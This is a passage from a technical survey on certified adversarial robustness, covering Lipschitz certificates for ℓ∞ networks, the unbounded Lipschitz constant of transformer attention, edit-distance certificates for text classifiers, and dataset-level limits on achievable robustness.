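|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 1.41ε |
| 3 | 48% | 1.73ε |
| 10 | 99.8% | 3.16ε |

Leino proves that if the score can be any Lipschitz function, every decision boundary of a Lipschitz classifier has a score for which the certificate covers exactly the robust inputs. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary is such a score. In the corner example, its value at (x₁, x₂) is √(x₁² + x₂²) when both coordinates are positive, which no piecewise linear network can match exactly.

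A piecewise linear network can come closer to a tight bound by using more pieces. Including (x₁ + x₂)/√2 as another function in the maximum leaves the decision boundary unchanged and raises the lowest ratio of certified radius to true distance from 0.71 to 0.92. In high dimensions, this approach requires many more pieces. Around a 100-dimensional corner, a maximum needs more than 700,000 linear functions to certify at least 90% of the true distance everywhere. Leino argues that tight certificates therefore require more capacity than the network needs to learn the boundary, and suggests developing activations that produce curved scores.

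Depth can greatly reduce the number of units needed for the extra pieces. Anil and colleagues describe how rotations and absolute values fold space. Vectors with two positive coordinates lie in a 90° wedge, which three such folds narrow to 11.25°. After a final rotation, one coordinate is at least 99.5% of the vector's original length. If we combine 1,024 positive coordinates in pairs this way, then repeat with the results until one number remains, that number is at least 95% of the full vector's length. This takes about 3,000 absolute values, and every layer can have ℓ2 norm 1. A network can therefore approximate the distance on the outer side of a 1,024-dimensional corner with a modest number of units, although training might not find such a solution.

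### Perturbations limited per pixel

In the ℓ∞ norm, this corner does not loosen the bound, because the score max(x₁, x₂) equals the true ℓ∞ distance to class B everywhere on A's side. At (1, 1), for example, both are 1. However, the maximum is difficult to compute with Lipschitz-constrained layers.

The maximum of two numbers is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + |x₁ − x₂|/2. In ℓ2, a network can compute this with a rotation, an absolute value and another rotation, and the product of its layer norms is 1. In ℓ∞, computing each of the two terms takes a weight row of norm 1, but adding them takes a row of norm 2.

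Zhang and colleagues prove that no other arrangement avoids this problem if each activation is 1-Lipschitz and acts on a single unit. This is why the limit in the first section is 1/(2d). Logical OR is a simple example with d + 1 data points. The all-zero vector has label 0, and the d vectors with a single 1 have label 1. Any two of these points are at ℓ∞ distance 1, so a certified radius of 1/2 is possible.

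The proof compares the all-zero vector with each of the other d vectors:

1. In the first layer, switching on coordinate i changes a unit's output by at most the size of its i-th weight. These sizes add up to at most 1, so the d changes also add up to at most 1.
2. A unit in a later layer takes a weighted combination of such units, and the sizes of its weights again add up to at most 1. Its d changes therefore add up to at most 1 too.
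3. The changes in the two class scores add up to at most 2 over all d comparisons, so in some comparison they add up to at most 2/d.
4. The label differs between the two points in that comparison. If the network classifies both correctly, their margins add up to at most 2/d, so one margin is at most 1/d.
5. The ℓ∞ certificate divides the margin by 2, which gives a radius of at most 1/(2d).

For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, this limit is about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. A network can reach it by averaging all the coordinates, subtracting 1/(2d), and using the result as one score and its negative as the other. The same bound holds for logical AND, where it follows from the all-ones vector and the d vectors that contain a single 0.

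These networks also cannot approximate the maximum, the minimum or any other k-th largest coordinate of a d-dimensional input. When the coordinates range from 0 to 1, every such network has a worst-case error of at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). Always returning 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, so in high dimensions the best network is hardly better than that constant.

Preserving the size of the gradient is therefore not enough in ℓ∞. The activation |x| has slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere, but the theorem still applies to it. *Incremental stability in p = 1 and p = ∞* (2026) uses activations whose Jacobian has norm 1 almost everywhere, so the activations add no slack. For elementwise activations, the result by Zhang and colleagues shows that the weight constraints can still prevent a network from representing the right function.

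### Networks that can compute a maximum

GroupSort avoids the limit because sorting compares units with each other. If the groups are large enough to contain all d coordinates, a single sort finds the maximum. MaxMin compares only two values at a time, so it needs depth. Finding the maximum of 784 pixels through pairwise comparisons takes ten rounds, so the network has 11 layers including the output layer. Zhang and colleagues prove that no MaxMin network with ten or fewer layers can approximate the maximum of 784 inputs, however wide it is. A network with four layers, the most that earlier work had used, has an error of at least 0.495 on some input. The depth needed to represent every Boolean function of d inputs grows in proportion to d.

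In an ℓ∞-distance network, each unit computes ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the largest absolute difference between the coordinates of its input and a learned vector, plus a constant. If all inputs are between 0 and 1, setting b and every entry of w to −1 makes the unit output the largest input, so one unit can compute OR. Two layers can represent any Boolean function, and they can output the k-th largest coordinate for any k. The two-layer construction uses exponentially many units for some functions, such as the median, but a deeper network can compute the median with a polynomial number.

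Zhang and colleagues combine both designs in SortNet. Each unit adds its own offsets to its inputs, applies an activation such as the absolute value, sorts the results and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Sorting in every layer is slow, so their practical version uses the weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, applied from the largest value to the smallest. For non-negative values, this weighted sum equals the expected maximum when each value is independently set to zero with probability ρ. During training, the network can therefore randomly mask the values and take their maximum instead of sorting them. With ρ = 0 and the absolute value as the activation, SortNet becomes an ℓ∞-distance network.

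## How tight are Lipschitz bounds for transformers and text?

The networks in the previous section have layers with finite Lipschitz constants. Transformers, the networks used in most language models, also contain attention layers, and the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. Attention then replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the i-th output is

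V · (P_i1 x₁ + … + P_in xₙ), with P_ij proportional to exp(x_j · A x_i),

where A and V are learned matrices and the weights P_i1, …, P_in add up to 1. Because this rule compares tokens by an inner product, it is called dot-product attention.

### Three tokens with an unlimited slope

Suppose the tokens are single numbers, A = V = 1, and the sequence is (0, s, −s). The first token's inner products are all 0, so each token gets a weight of 1/3 and the first token's output is 0. If we move the first token to 1/s, the weights become about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and its output becomes about 0.58s. For s = 100, moving the token by 0.01 moves the output by about 58.

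The slope of the first output at 0 is the variance of the three tokens plus 1/3, which equals (2s² + 1)/3. This is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and it grows without limit as s increases. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) use the same argument in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* to prove that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz in any ℓp norm, unless some of its weight matrices are zero.

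They also propose a replacement, L2 attention, which makes P_ij proportional to exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²), up to learned weights, so distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example, the weighted variance never exceeds about 0.46 for any s. The Lipschitz constant of L2 attention is finite, but their bound on it grows with the number of tokens n, roughly like log n in ℓ∞ and √n · log n in ℓ2.

### Tokens of limited length

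Transformers normalize their tokens, so the vectors that enter an attention layer have at most some length R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that dot-product attention then has an ℓ2 constant of at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n).

Their theorem for ordinary attention has 4n + 1 where the proof gives n + 1. The bound grows like √n. To show that the Lipschitz constant itself can grow this fast, they use a sequence in which one token differs from all the others and the others attend mainly to it. If that token moves, the other n − 1 outputs all move by the same amount, so their combined movement is √(n − 1) times as long as the movement of one output.

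For example, suppose A = V = 1, the first token is at 6 and all the others are at 3. Each token at 3 then puts e⁹ (about 8,100) times as much weight on the first token as on any other single token.

| Number of other tokens | Combined movement of their outputs per unit moved by the first token | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 630 |
| 10,000 | 267 | 6,200 |
| 1 million | 80 | 62,000 |
| 100 million | 8 | 620,000 |

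A million other tokens together outweigh the first token's advantage, so its influence falls. Castin and colleagues prove that when V is the identity matrix, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for n up to 1 + e^(2γR²). Here γ is the larger of the absolute value of A's most negative real eigenvalue and an eighth of its largest positive one. They found that γR² is between about 100 and 1,000 in the language models BERT and GPT-2, so the bound holds for text of any realistic length.

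The bound's growth with n is therefore tight, but its size may not be. The first row of the table shows a 57-fold gap, though another sequence of 101 tokens may come closer to the bound.

### A sequence as a distribution

Without a mask or position information, attention does not depend on token order. We can therefore treat a sequence of n tokens as a distribution with mass 1/n at each token, and compare sequences by their Wasserstein distance. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) points out that this also works for sentences of different lengths. For instance, turning (0, 1) into (0, 1, 1) moves a sixth of the mass a distance of 1, so their order-2 distance is √(1/6), or about 0.41.

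In this distance, attention has a Lipschitz constant of at most

‖V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²),

whatever the length of the sequence. The same number bounds the ordinary ℓ2 constant for every n. But it is enormous. In the example above, with R = 6, it is about 2 × 10³³, and the √n bound is smaller for any sequence of fewer than about 10⁶³ tokens.

Castin and colleagues test this bound with two clusters of very unequal size. A share e^(−2γR²) of the mass sits at one point and the rest at another, and about half the attention weight of the large cluster falls on the small one. Moving the small cluster changes the input very little in Wasserstein distance, because it has so little mass, but shifts nearly all the outputs. The resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows like R² · e^(γR²).

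They conclude that the upper bound cannot be improved significantly. This is true of its exponential form, but the exponents differ by a factor of at least 2, because γ is at most ‖A‖, and by a factor of 16 in the example. The row with 10,000 other tokens is close to this construction, and its value of 267 is about 31 orders of magnitude below the bound.

Text generators use masked attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so order matters. Castin and colleagues add each token's position to the distribution and allow mass to move only between equal positions. The same bound then holds, but two sequences that occupy different positions are infinitely far apart, so the bound doesn't limit the effect of inserting or deleting a token.

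### Slopes on real text

Castin and colleagues also measured the local slope of attention layers on passages of n tokens, with n up to 100. In BERT, the slope grew roughly like n^(1/4) on real text and like √n on sequences built like the one in the table. In trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because the token vectors were longer in longer passages.

These measurements are slopes at single inputs, so they don't give certificates. If V is the identity, for example, the slope at a sequence of identical tokens is only 1.

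### Multiplying over depth

A transformer block adds the output of an attention layer to its input, then does the same with a small feedforward network. Each of the two parts normalizes its input first. The earlier version of the paper by Le and colleagues bounds the constant of a whole transformer by multiplying

(1 + L_norm · L_attention) · (1 + L_norm · L_feedforward)

over all blocks, along with the constants of the first and last layers. With H blocks, the √n bound for attention makes this product grow like n^(H/2).

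Suppose a transformer has 12 blocks and takes 100 tokens as input. Let the attention constant be √100 = 10 and all other constants be 1. Each block has a bound of 11 · 2 = 22, so the bound for all 12 blocks is 22¹², or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶. A margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than 10⁻¹⁵.

Even this estimate understates how steep normalization can be. Normalization divides a token by roughly its own length, so its slope is very large near zero. Software adds a small constant to the mean square or variance before taking the square root. If that constant is 10⁻⁵, the slope can reach 316, and the product rises to about 10⁷². Castin and colleagues suggest that their bound for R = 1 also covers attention combined with one common kind of normalization, but this leaves out the slope of the normalization itself.

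The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far too large even if we know each constant exactly, as with the ten |x| blocks. One example is a stack of 12 attention layers, without normalization or feedforward parts, in which every token attends only to the first token. Each layer then adds the first token to every token. For 100 tokens, each layer's exact ℓ2 constant is about 10.2, so the product is 1.3 × 10¹².

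The true constant is how far the output moves when the first token moves by 1. After one layer, the first token has moved by 2 and each of the others by 1. After 12 layers, it has moved by 4,096 and each of the others by 4,095, a combined movement of about 41,000. The product is therefore about 30 million times too large. A layer stretches a movement by 10.2 only if nearly all of it is in the first token. The first layer spreads the movement over all the tokens, so the second layer stretches it by only about 3 and the later ones by little more than 2.

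### Image transformers

For images, a designer can fix the number of tokens and divide each attention layer by its bound, which Castin and colleagues call a promising option. However, with the numbers in the first row of the table, the divisor would be 630, and the slope at a sequence of identical tokens would fall from 1 to about 0.0016.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites several attempts to build Lipschitz or certified transformers, but none with attention appears to have matched the certified radii of the best convolutional networks. *LipNeXt* (2026) borrows design choices from transformers but uses neither convolutions nor attention, whose Lipschitz constant is hard to control. It reports higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. A transformer's general layout is therefore compatible with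 strong certificates, and attention is the part that is hard to certify.

### Counting edits

Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a letter by an arbitrarily small amount. A natural measure of the change to a text is the edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives a Lipschitz certificate for Levenshtein distance. The classifier represents each character by a vector, applies convolutional layers, sums the outputs over all positions and computes the class scores. The paper tracks an edit through the layers using a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the total, and replacing one vector with another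 adds the distance between them.

The Lipschitz constant for a pair of classes is at most the product of three factors:

1. The most that one edit can change the sequence of character vectors. This is either the length of the longest vector or the largest distance between two vectors, whichever is greater.
2. For each convolutional layer, the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position the filter covers. One input vector affects the outputs at all these positions.
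3. The dual norm of the difference between the two classes' final weights.

The certified number of edits is the margin divided by this constant, rounded down.

The constant can be exact, as it is for a small classifier that scores class A by the number of a's in a string and class B by the number of b's. We can represent "a" by (1, 0), "b" by (0, 1) and every other character by (0, 0). In the ℓ1 norm, the first factor is 2 and the others are 1. The string "aaaaa" has a margin of 5, so the certificate is 2.5, which rounds down to 2. Replacing two a's with b's leaves A ahead by 3 to 2, but replacing a third makes B win.

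With six a's, the ratio is exactly 3, so the published formula would certify three edits, but three replacements produce a tie. The formula therefore needs a small correction when the ratio is a whole number.

### How much text the certificate covers

We can measure the slack exactly for a single edit, because a sentence has few enough neighbours to check them all. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this, checking as many as 85,686 neighbours for one news item. Two edits give billions of neighbours, so they used an attack instead, which gives only an upper limit on the true accuracy. For each dataset, the table shows the norm with the best certified accuracy at one edit.

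| Dataset | No edits | One edit, true | One edit, certified | Two edits, under attack | Two edits, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

The certificate is nearly exact on Fake-News, though that test used only 50 articles, but it misses more than half of the robust predictions on SST-2 and IMDB. Its main advantage is speed. On AG-News it took about 0.01 seconds per text, while checking every neighbour took 29 seconds. An older method that tracks the range of possible values through the network certified more texts on SST-2 and IMDB, but it took at least as long as checking every neighbour, which gives the exact answer.

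The models had a single convolutional layer, and training kept their Lipschitz constant at 1 or below, which greatly reduced their accuracy. In a separate comparison on SST-2, ordinarily trained models reached 86–89% accuracy but certified nothing, while the constrained models reached 63–67% and certified 7–11%. Always guessing the same class would give about 56% accuracy.

Longer texts were easier to certify. On SST-2, certified sentences averaged 127 characters and the rest averaged 98. The authors suggest that this is because one character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. The architecture may also contribute, since the scores add up evidence from every position while the effect of one edit has a fixed limit.

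### The smallest possible perturbation

Even a tiny certified radius covers some perturbations of an image, but a radius of 0.9 edits covers no changes to a text, because the smallest change is one whole edit. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin must therefore exceed 1 before the certificate covers any other text.

One edit can also change the meaning of a text greatly, as when "now" becomes "not". The number of edits depends on the unit being counted. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies language models by a form of smoothing, counts the words that differ between two texts of equal length. Changing "good" to "bad" is one word edit but three character edits. Converting either count into the other requires knowing which words an attacker may use.

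Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why their method does not extend to transformers: attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, transformers perform poorly on single characters, and the usual alternative is a tokenizer, which groups characters before they reach the network. A single typo can change how a tokenizer splits a word, so one edit may replace several tokens and shift the position of every later one.

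*WARP* (2026) avoids these problems by certifying only the later part of a transformer. It adjusts the weights of an inner layer until every text in a chosen set has a margin of at least γ, then certifies an ℓ2 radius of γ/(2L) around each text's internal representation. Because L bounds how fast the margin changes, a radius twice as large, γ/L, would also be valid. But the certificate covers small changes to the internal representation, not edits to the text. To certify robustness to any single edit, we would also need to prove that no such edit moves the representation further than the certified radius, which requires a bound on the earlier layers, including their attention.

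## How much robustness does the data allow any classifier to have?

The data limit how large certified radii can be. If two inputs with different labels are a distance c apart, no classifier can label both correctly and have a certified radius above c/2 at both, because it can give their midpoint only one label. Better bounds, architectures or training methods cannot raise this limit, but a Lipschitz certificate can reach it.

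### Classes that are a fixed distance apart

Let A and B be the sets of inputs in two classes, and suppose that every point of A is at least c away from every point of B. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use the score

F(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / c,

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of a set. Moving x by t changes each distance by at most t, so F has Lipschitz constant at most 2/c. At a point of A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B is at least c. The margin is therefore at least 1 and the certified radius is at least c/2. The same holds for B. With more than two classes, we can use minus the distance to each class as its score, which gives the same radius.

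The certified radius is exact for the closest pair of points from opposite classes, but it can be too small elsewhere. For example, let A contain the points 0 and 3 on a line, and let B contain only the point 4, so that c = 1. The decision boundary is at 3.5. At 0 the margin is 4 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, so the certified radius is 2, while the distance to the boundary is 3.5.

This guarantee, cited in the first section, comes from *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, whose proof uses a different function. That function has a cone of radius c/2 around every data point, pointing up for one class and down for the other, and is zero everywhere else, so a new image more than c/2 from every training image is a tie between the classes. According to the paper, this function would probably generalize poorly.

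### How far apart images are

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance between each training image and the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half of it | Usual attack radius |
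|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The last two datasets needed cleaning first because they contained a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. After that, it was possible for a classifier to be correct and certifiably robust on every training image at the usual attack radius.

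*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* reports that 95% of images are more than 4.06 (MNIST) or 4.58 (CIFAR-10) in ℓ2 distance from the nearest image of another class, so robust radii of about half that, 2.0 and 2.3, are possible for those images. The CIFAR-10 radius is about 16 times the 0.141 at which Tobler and colleagues certified 36% of test images.

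These distances are measured on samples, and the smallest distance can only shrink as a dataset grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness is possible on the underlying distribution. But they found that test images were at least as far from training images of other classes as the training images themselves were, which suggests that very close pairs are rare.

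Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the main comparison kept 91.2% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 48.6% on the test images, so most of the shortfall on the test images came from poor generalization. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised the test figure to 52.3%.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that such a shortfall can be unavoidable. For any dataset size, it constructs a family of distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple algorithm learns a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy by using one coordinate that always reveals the label. Yet every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy over the family. The theorem shows that well-separated classes and high ordinary accuracy do not guarantee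 that robustness is learnable, but it does not establish that natural images behave like this family.

### When the classes overlap

A single image that appears twice with different labels makes c zero, even if all the other images are far from the opposite class. It is therefore more useful to ask what share of the data a classifier can get right under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, answer this for two equally common classes, A and B, and an adversary that can move every input by up to ε:

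1. If a point of A and a point of B are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to the same place. Any classifier is then wrong about at least one of them.
2. Pair all the mass of A with all the mass of B. Charge a cost of 1 for every pair more than 2ε apart and 0 for every other pair.
3. Under attack, a classifier can be right about both members of a pair with cost 1, but only about one member of a pair with cost 0. Its robust accuracy on A plus its robust accuracy on B is therefore at most 1 plus the average cost.
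4. Choose the pairing with the lowest average cost, T. The average of the two accuracies is at most (1 + T)/2, so

robust error ≥ (1 − T)/2.

This is a transport problem like the one in Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, but with a threshold in place of the distance.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains the bound. For a finite dataset, this follows from a classical theorem about matchings. If the best pairing has k pairs with cost 0, we can remove k points so that no two remaining points of opposite classes are within 2ε of each other. The difference-of-distances score then certifies every remaining point at radius ε. So on a finite dataset with two classes, a Lipschitz certificate can certify as many points as any classifier could get right under attack.

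For example, let ε = 1, let A contain 0, 2 and 2.5, and let B contain 3, 8 and 9. The point 3 is within 2ε of both 2 and 2.5, and no other points from opposite classes are that close. Since 3 can be paired with only one of them, only one pair can have cost 0. The lowest average cost is 2/3, and the least possible error is 1/6. A classifier achieves this by misclassifying 3 and classifying the other five points robustly.

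Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for two classes of each of three image datasets, using 2,000 training images per class. Under ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5. At that point the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. On CIFAR-10 the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to about ε = 0.2, while defences at the time worked only up to 0.1.

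Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training stopped converging at ε = 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the best possible classifier fell to chance at a much larger ε on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. Training therefore failed at the smallest ε on the dataset whose classes were furthest apart, so overlap between the classes does not explain the failure.

The bound is exact for the sampled images but tends to be optimistic about the full distribution. The best classifier for a sample can be fitted to those particular images, so its error on them is on average no higher than the best error on the distribution. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related transport bounds that use the high-dimensional geometry of the class distributions.

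With more than two classes, the best robust accuracy depends on which pairs and larger sets of points the adversary can bring together. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) record every set of differently labelled points that the adversary can move to the same place, then find the lowest possible error by linear programming. Suppose there are three equally common points from three classes, and the adversary can bring any two of them together. If it can also bring all three together, the best robust accuracy is 1/3. If it cannot, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible labels reaches 1/2. A deterministic classifier still gets only one of the three points right, so an ordinary Lipschitz certificate cannot reach the optimum in this case. They also found that adversarially trained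 networks fell much further short of the optimum with several classes than with two.

### Two Gaussian classes

In one simple problem, every bound is exact. Suppose two equally common classes have means at distance 1 from the origin, on opposite sides, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. Let u be the unit vector pointing towards the mean of class A. Without an adversary, the best classifier predicts A when u · x is positive. It makes an error when the noise moves an input more than two standard deviations from its class mean towards the other class, which happens 2.3% of the time.

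If the adversary can move every input by up to ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, it can cause any input from class A with u · x below 0.5 to be misclassified. That threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, so the error rises to 15.9%.

We can show that no classifier does better by shifting each class by 0.5 towards the other. The shifted distributions overlap in 31.7% of their mass. Points that coincide after the shift started exactly 1 apart, which is 2ε, so pairing them has zero cost. The average cost is therefore at most 0.683, and the least possible error is at least (1 − 0.683)/2, or 15.9%.

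The linear score u · x is the signed distance to the decision boundary, so its certificate is exact and the certified robust accuracy is 84.1%, the highest any classifier can have. Smoothing with Gaussian noise does not change the certificate, because the classifier's decision regions are half-spaces.

| ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible error | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 50% |

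The separation argument gives nothing for this problem, since Gaussian distributions extend everywhere and the distance between the classes is zero.

The same linear classifier is optimal for every ε because the adversary's budget and the noise are the same in every direction. But under ℓ∞ attacks, the best classifier can depend on ε. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and class A's mean is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.2 in each of 100 others, while class B's mean is the negative of class A's. With ε = 0.2, the adversary can cancel the difference between the class means in the other 100 coordinates, so the best robust classifier ignores them.

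| Classifier | Error without attack | Error at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all coordinates, weighted by the mean | 1.3% | 36.0% |
| Uses only the first coordinate | 15.9% | 21.2% |

Both classifiers are linear, so their certificates are exact. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this example comes entirely from the data and the threat model. Yang and colleagues argue that the image datasets they measured have no such inherent trade-off, because the classes are separated by more than twice the usual attack radius.

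### Concentrated data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, give one necessary condition and one sufficient condition on the shape of a distribution for a robust classifier to exist. They assume that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and that no perturbation of length ε takes a data point outside it.

Their necessary condition is that if a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, at least one class must have 1 − δ of its mass in a set of volume at most C · e^(−dε), where d is the number of input dimensions and C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. This is because the robust points must lie inside the region, at least ε from its boundary, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. For example, reducing the radius of a unit ball by ε leaves (1 − ε)^d of its volume, which is less than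 10⁻¹³ for d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01. If we scale CIFAR-10 images to fit in the unit ball, this ε corresponds to an ordinary ℓ2 perturbation of about 0.55.

The condition can add almost nothing to the assumptions. If 95% of images show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5%. It labels the whole ball "dog", so the theorem implies only that the dogs lie at least ε inside the ball, which was already an assumption.

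Both classes could be concentrated in the same small set, so the sufficient condition also requires them to be separated. Each class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability mass in its own set and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Pal and colleagues prove that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

This guarantee can be twice the least possible error. In the first Gaussian example, let the set for class A be the inputs with u · x at least 0.5, and the set for class B its mirror image. Then δ and γ are both 15.9%, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 31.7%. The guarantee counts the same vulnerable points twice, once for being outside their own set and once for being too close to the other.

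The two conditions help explain why earlier impossibility results need not apply to images. In one such result, for data on a high-dimensional sphere, every classifier is vulnerable on most of at least one class if the density of a class is nowhere very high. Pal and colleagues avoid this by placing one class in a small cap, with its density rising without limit towards the centre, and spreading the other class evenly over the rest of the sphere. If the cap has radius 0.1 and ε is 0.01, a flat boundary around the cap leaves about 10% of the first class vulnerable and almost none of the second.

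People recognize slightly altered images and some certified classifiers work, which suggests that natural image distributions are concentrated. But the sufficient condition only guarantees that a robust classifier exists and doesn't provide a general way to find one. Nobody has verified that the condition holds for the full distribution of natural images.

For a finite dataset and a given classifier, Chu replaces these conditions with an exact one. The classifier has a robust error of at most δ if and only if we can choose some data points from each class such that:

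- the chosen points make up at least 1 − δ of the data, and
- the classifier gives the correct label to every input within ε of a chosen point.

This nearly restates the definition, because the largest possible choice is the set of points that the classifier gets right under attack. Chu notes that finding this set is NP-hard. The volume condition is useless for a finite dataset, because a finite set of points has zero volume.

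Chu's condition describes how robust one classifier is on the given data. The transport bound shows whether any classifier could do better. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm can compute this bound efficiently. Neither result applies to images outside the dataset.

### Fitting noisy labels with few parameters

So far the classifier could be any function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how many parameters a model needs to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant. For n data points in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, they prove that fitting the data clearly below the noise level requires

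L ≥ roughly √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting below the noise level means having a smaller squared error on the training data than the randomness in the labels would leave if the model predicted the average label at every input.

The theorem assumes that the labels are partly random, that the parameters are bounded and affect the output smoothly, and that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*. Isoperimetry means that every Lipschitz function of the input is close to its average with very high probability. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere has this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of distributions with this property.

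The proof is easiest to follow for random labels of 1 and −1 that the model has to fit exactly:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. To fit the labels, it must equal 1 at about half the inputs and −1 at the others.
2. By isoperimetry, the function's values cluster around a single average. At least one of the two required values therefore has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
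3. The n inputs are independent, so the probability of fitting all of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
4. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

The bound is tight up to constants and logarithmic factors. Points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly at least 1 apart, so we can fit any labels by adding a smooth bump at each point. This function has a bounded Lipschitz constant and uses n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, we can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions, which brings the points closer together and raises the Lipschitz constant to about √(nd/p).

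For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, a model with 1.5 million parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of about 10. If it fits labels of 1 and −1 exactly, its margin is 1 at every training point and its global certified radius is at most about 0.1. The distances between the points would allow a radius of 0.5, but only a much larger model could certify that radius using its global Lipschitz constant.

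Despite its name, the law limits the Lipschitz constant, not the distance to the decision boundary. The ramp in the first section was steep only near the boundary, and most of its inputs were far from an error. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared slope. A small model could therefore be robust at most inputs even if its global Lipschitz constant gives a poor certificate.

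The law also doesn't apply to models that don't fit the noise. The linear classifier in the first Gaussian example needs only d weights and has the highest possible robust accuracy. It doesn't violate the law, because it doesn't fit the points that fall on the wrong side of its boundary.

Bounded parameters are necessary for networks with three layers, since Bubeck and Sellke construct one with huge weights that violates the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this assumption for two-layer networks with ReLU and other piecewise linear activations. With m hidden units, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor. Each unit bends the function along a flat boundary, and bends along different boundaries cannot cancel, so once we combine the units that share a boundary, a large weight makes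 the function steep. Shmalo's theorem covers inputs drawn from a Gaussian or uniformly from a sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relax the assumptions about the data. The second, for example, allows data points that depend on one another.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply the law to real images, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They replace the number of pixels with a much smaller effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. They estimate that MNIST requires 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, their estimate is 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times as many as robustly trained networks had at the time.

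These estimates depend on treating the difficult part of an image dataset as label noise, and nobody knows the right effective dimension. The theorem also concerns ℓ2 Lipschitz constants and the fit to training data, while the MNIST experiments used ℓ∞ attacks and measured accuracy on new images. The estimates are therefore a reason to try larger models, but they do not prove that smaller ones must fail.

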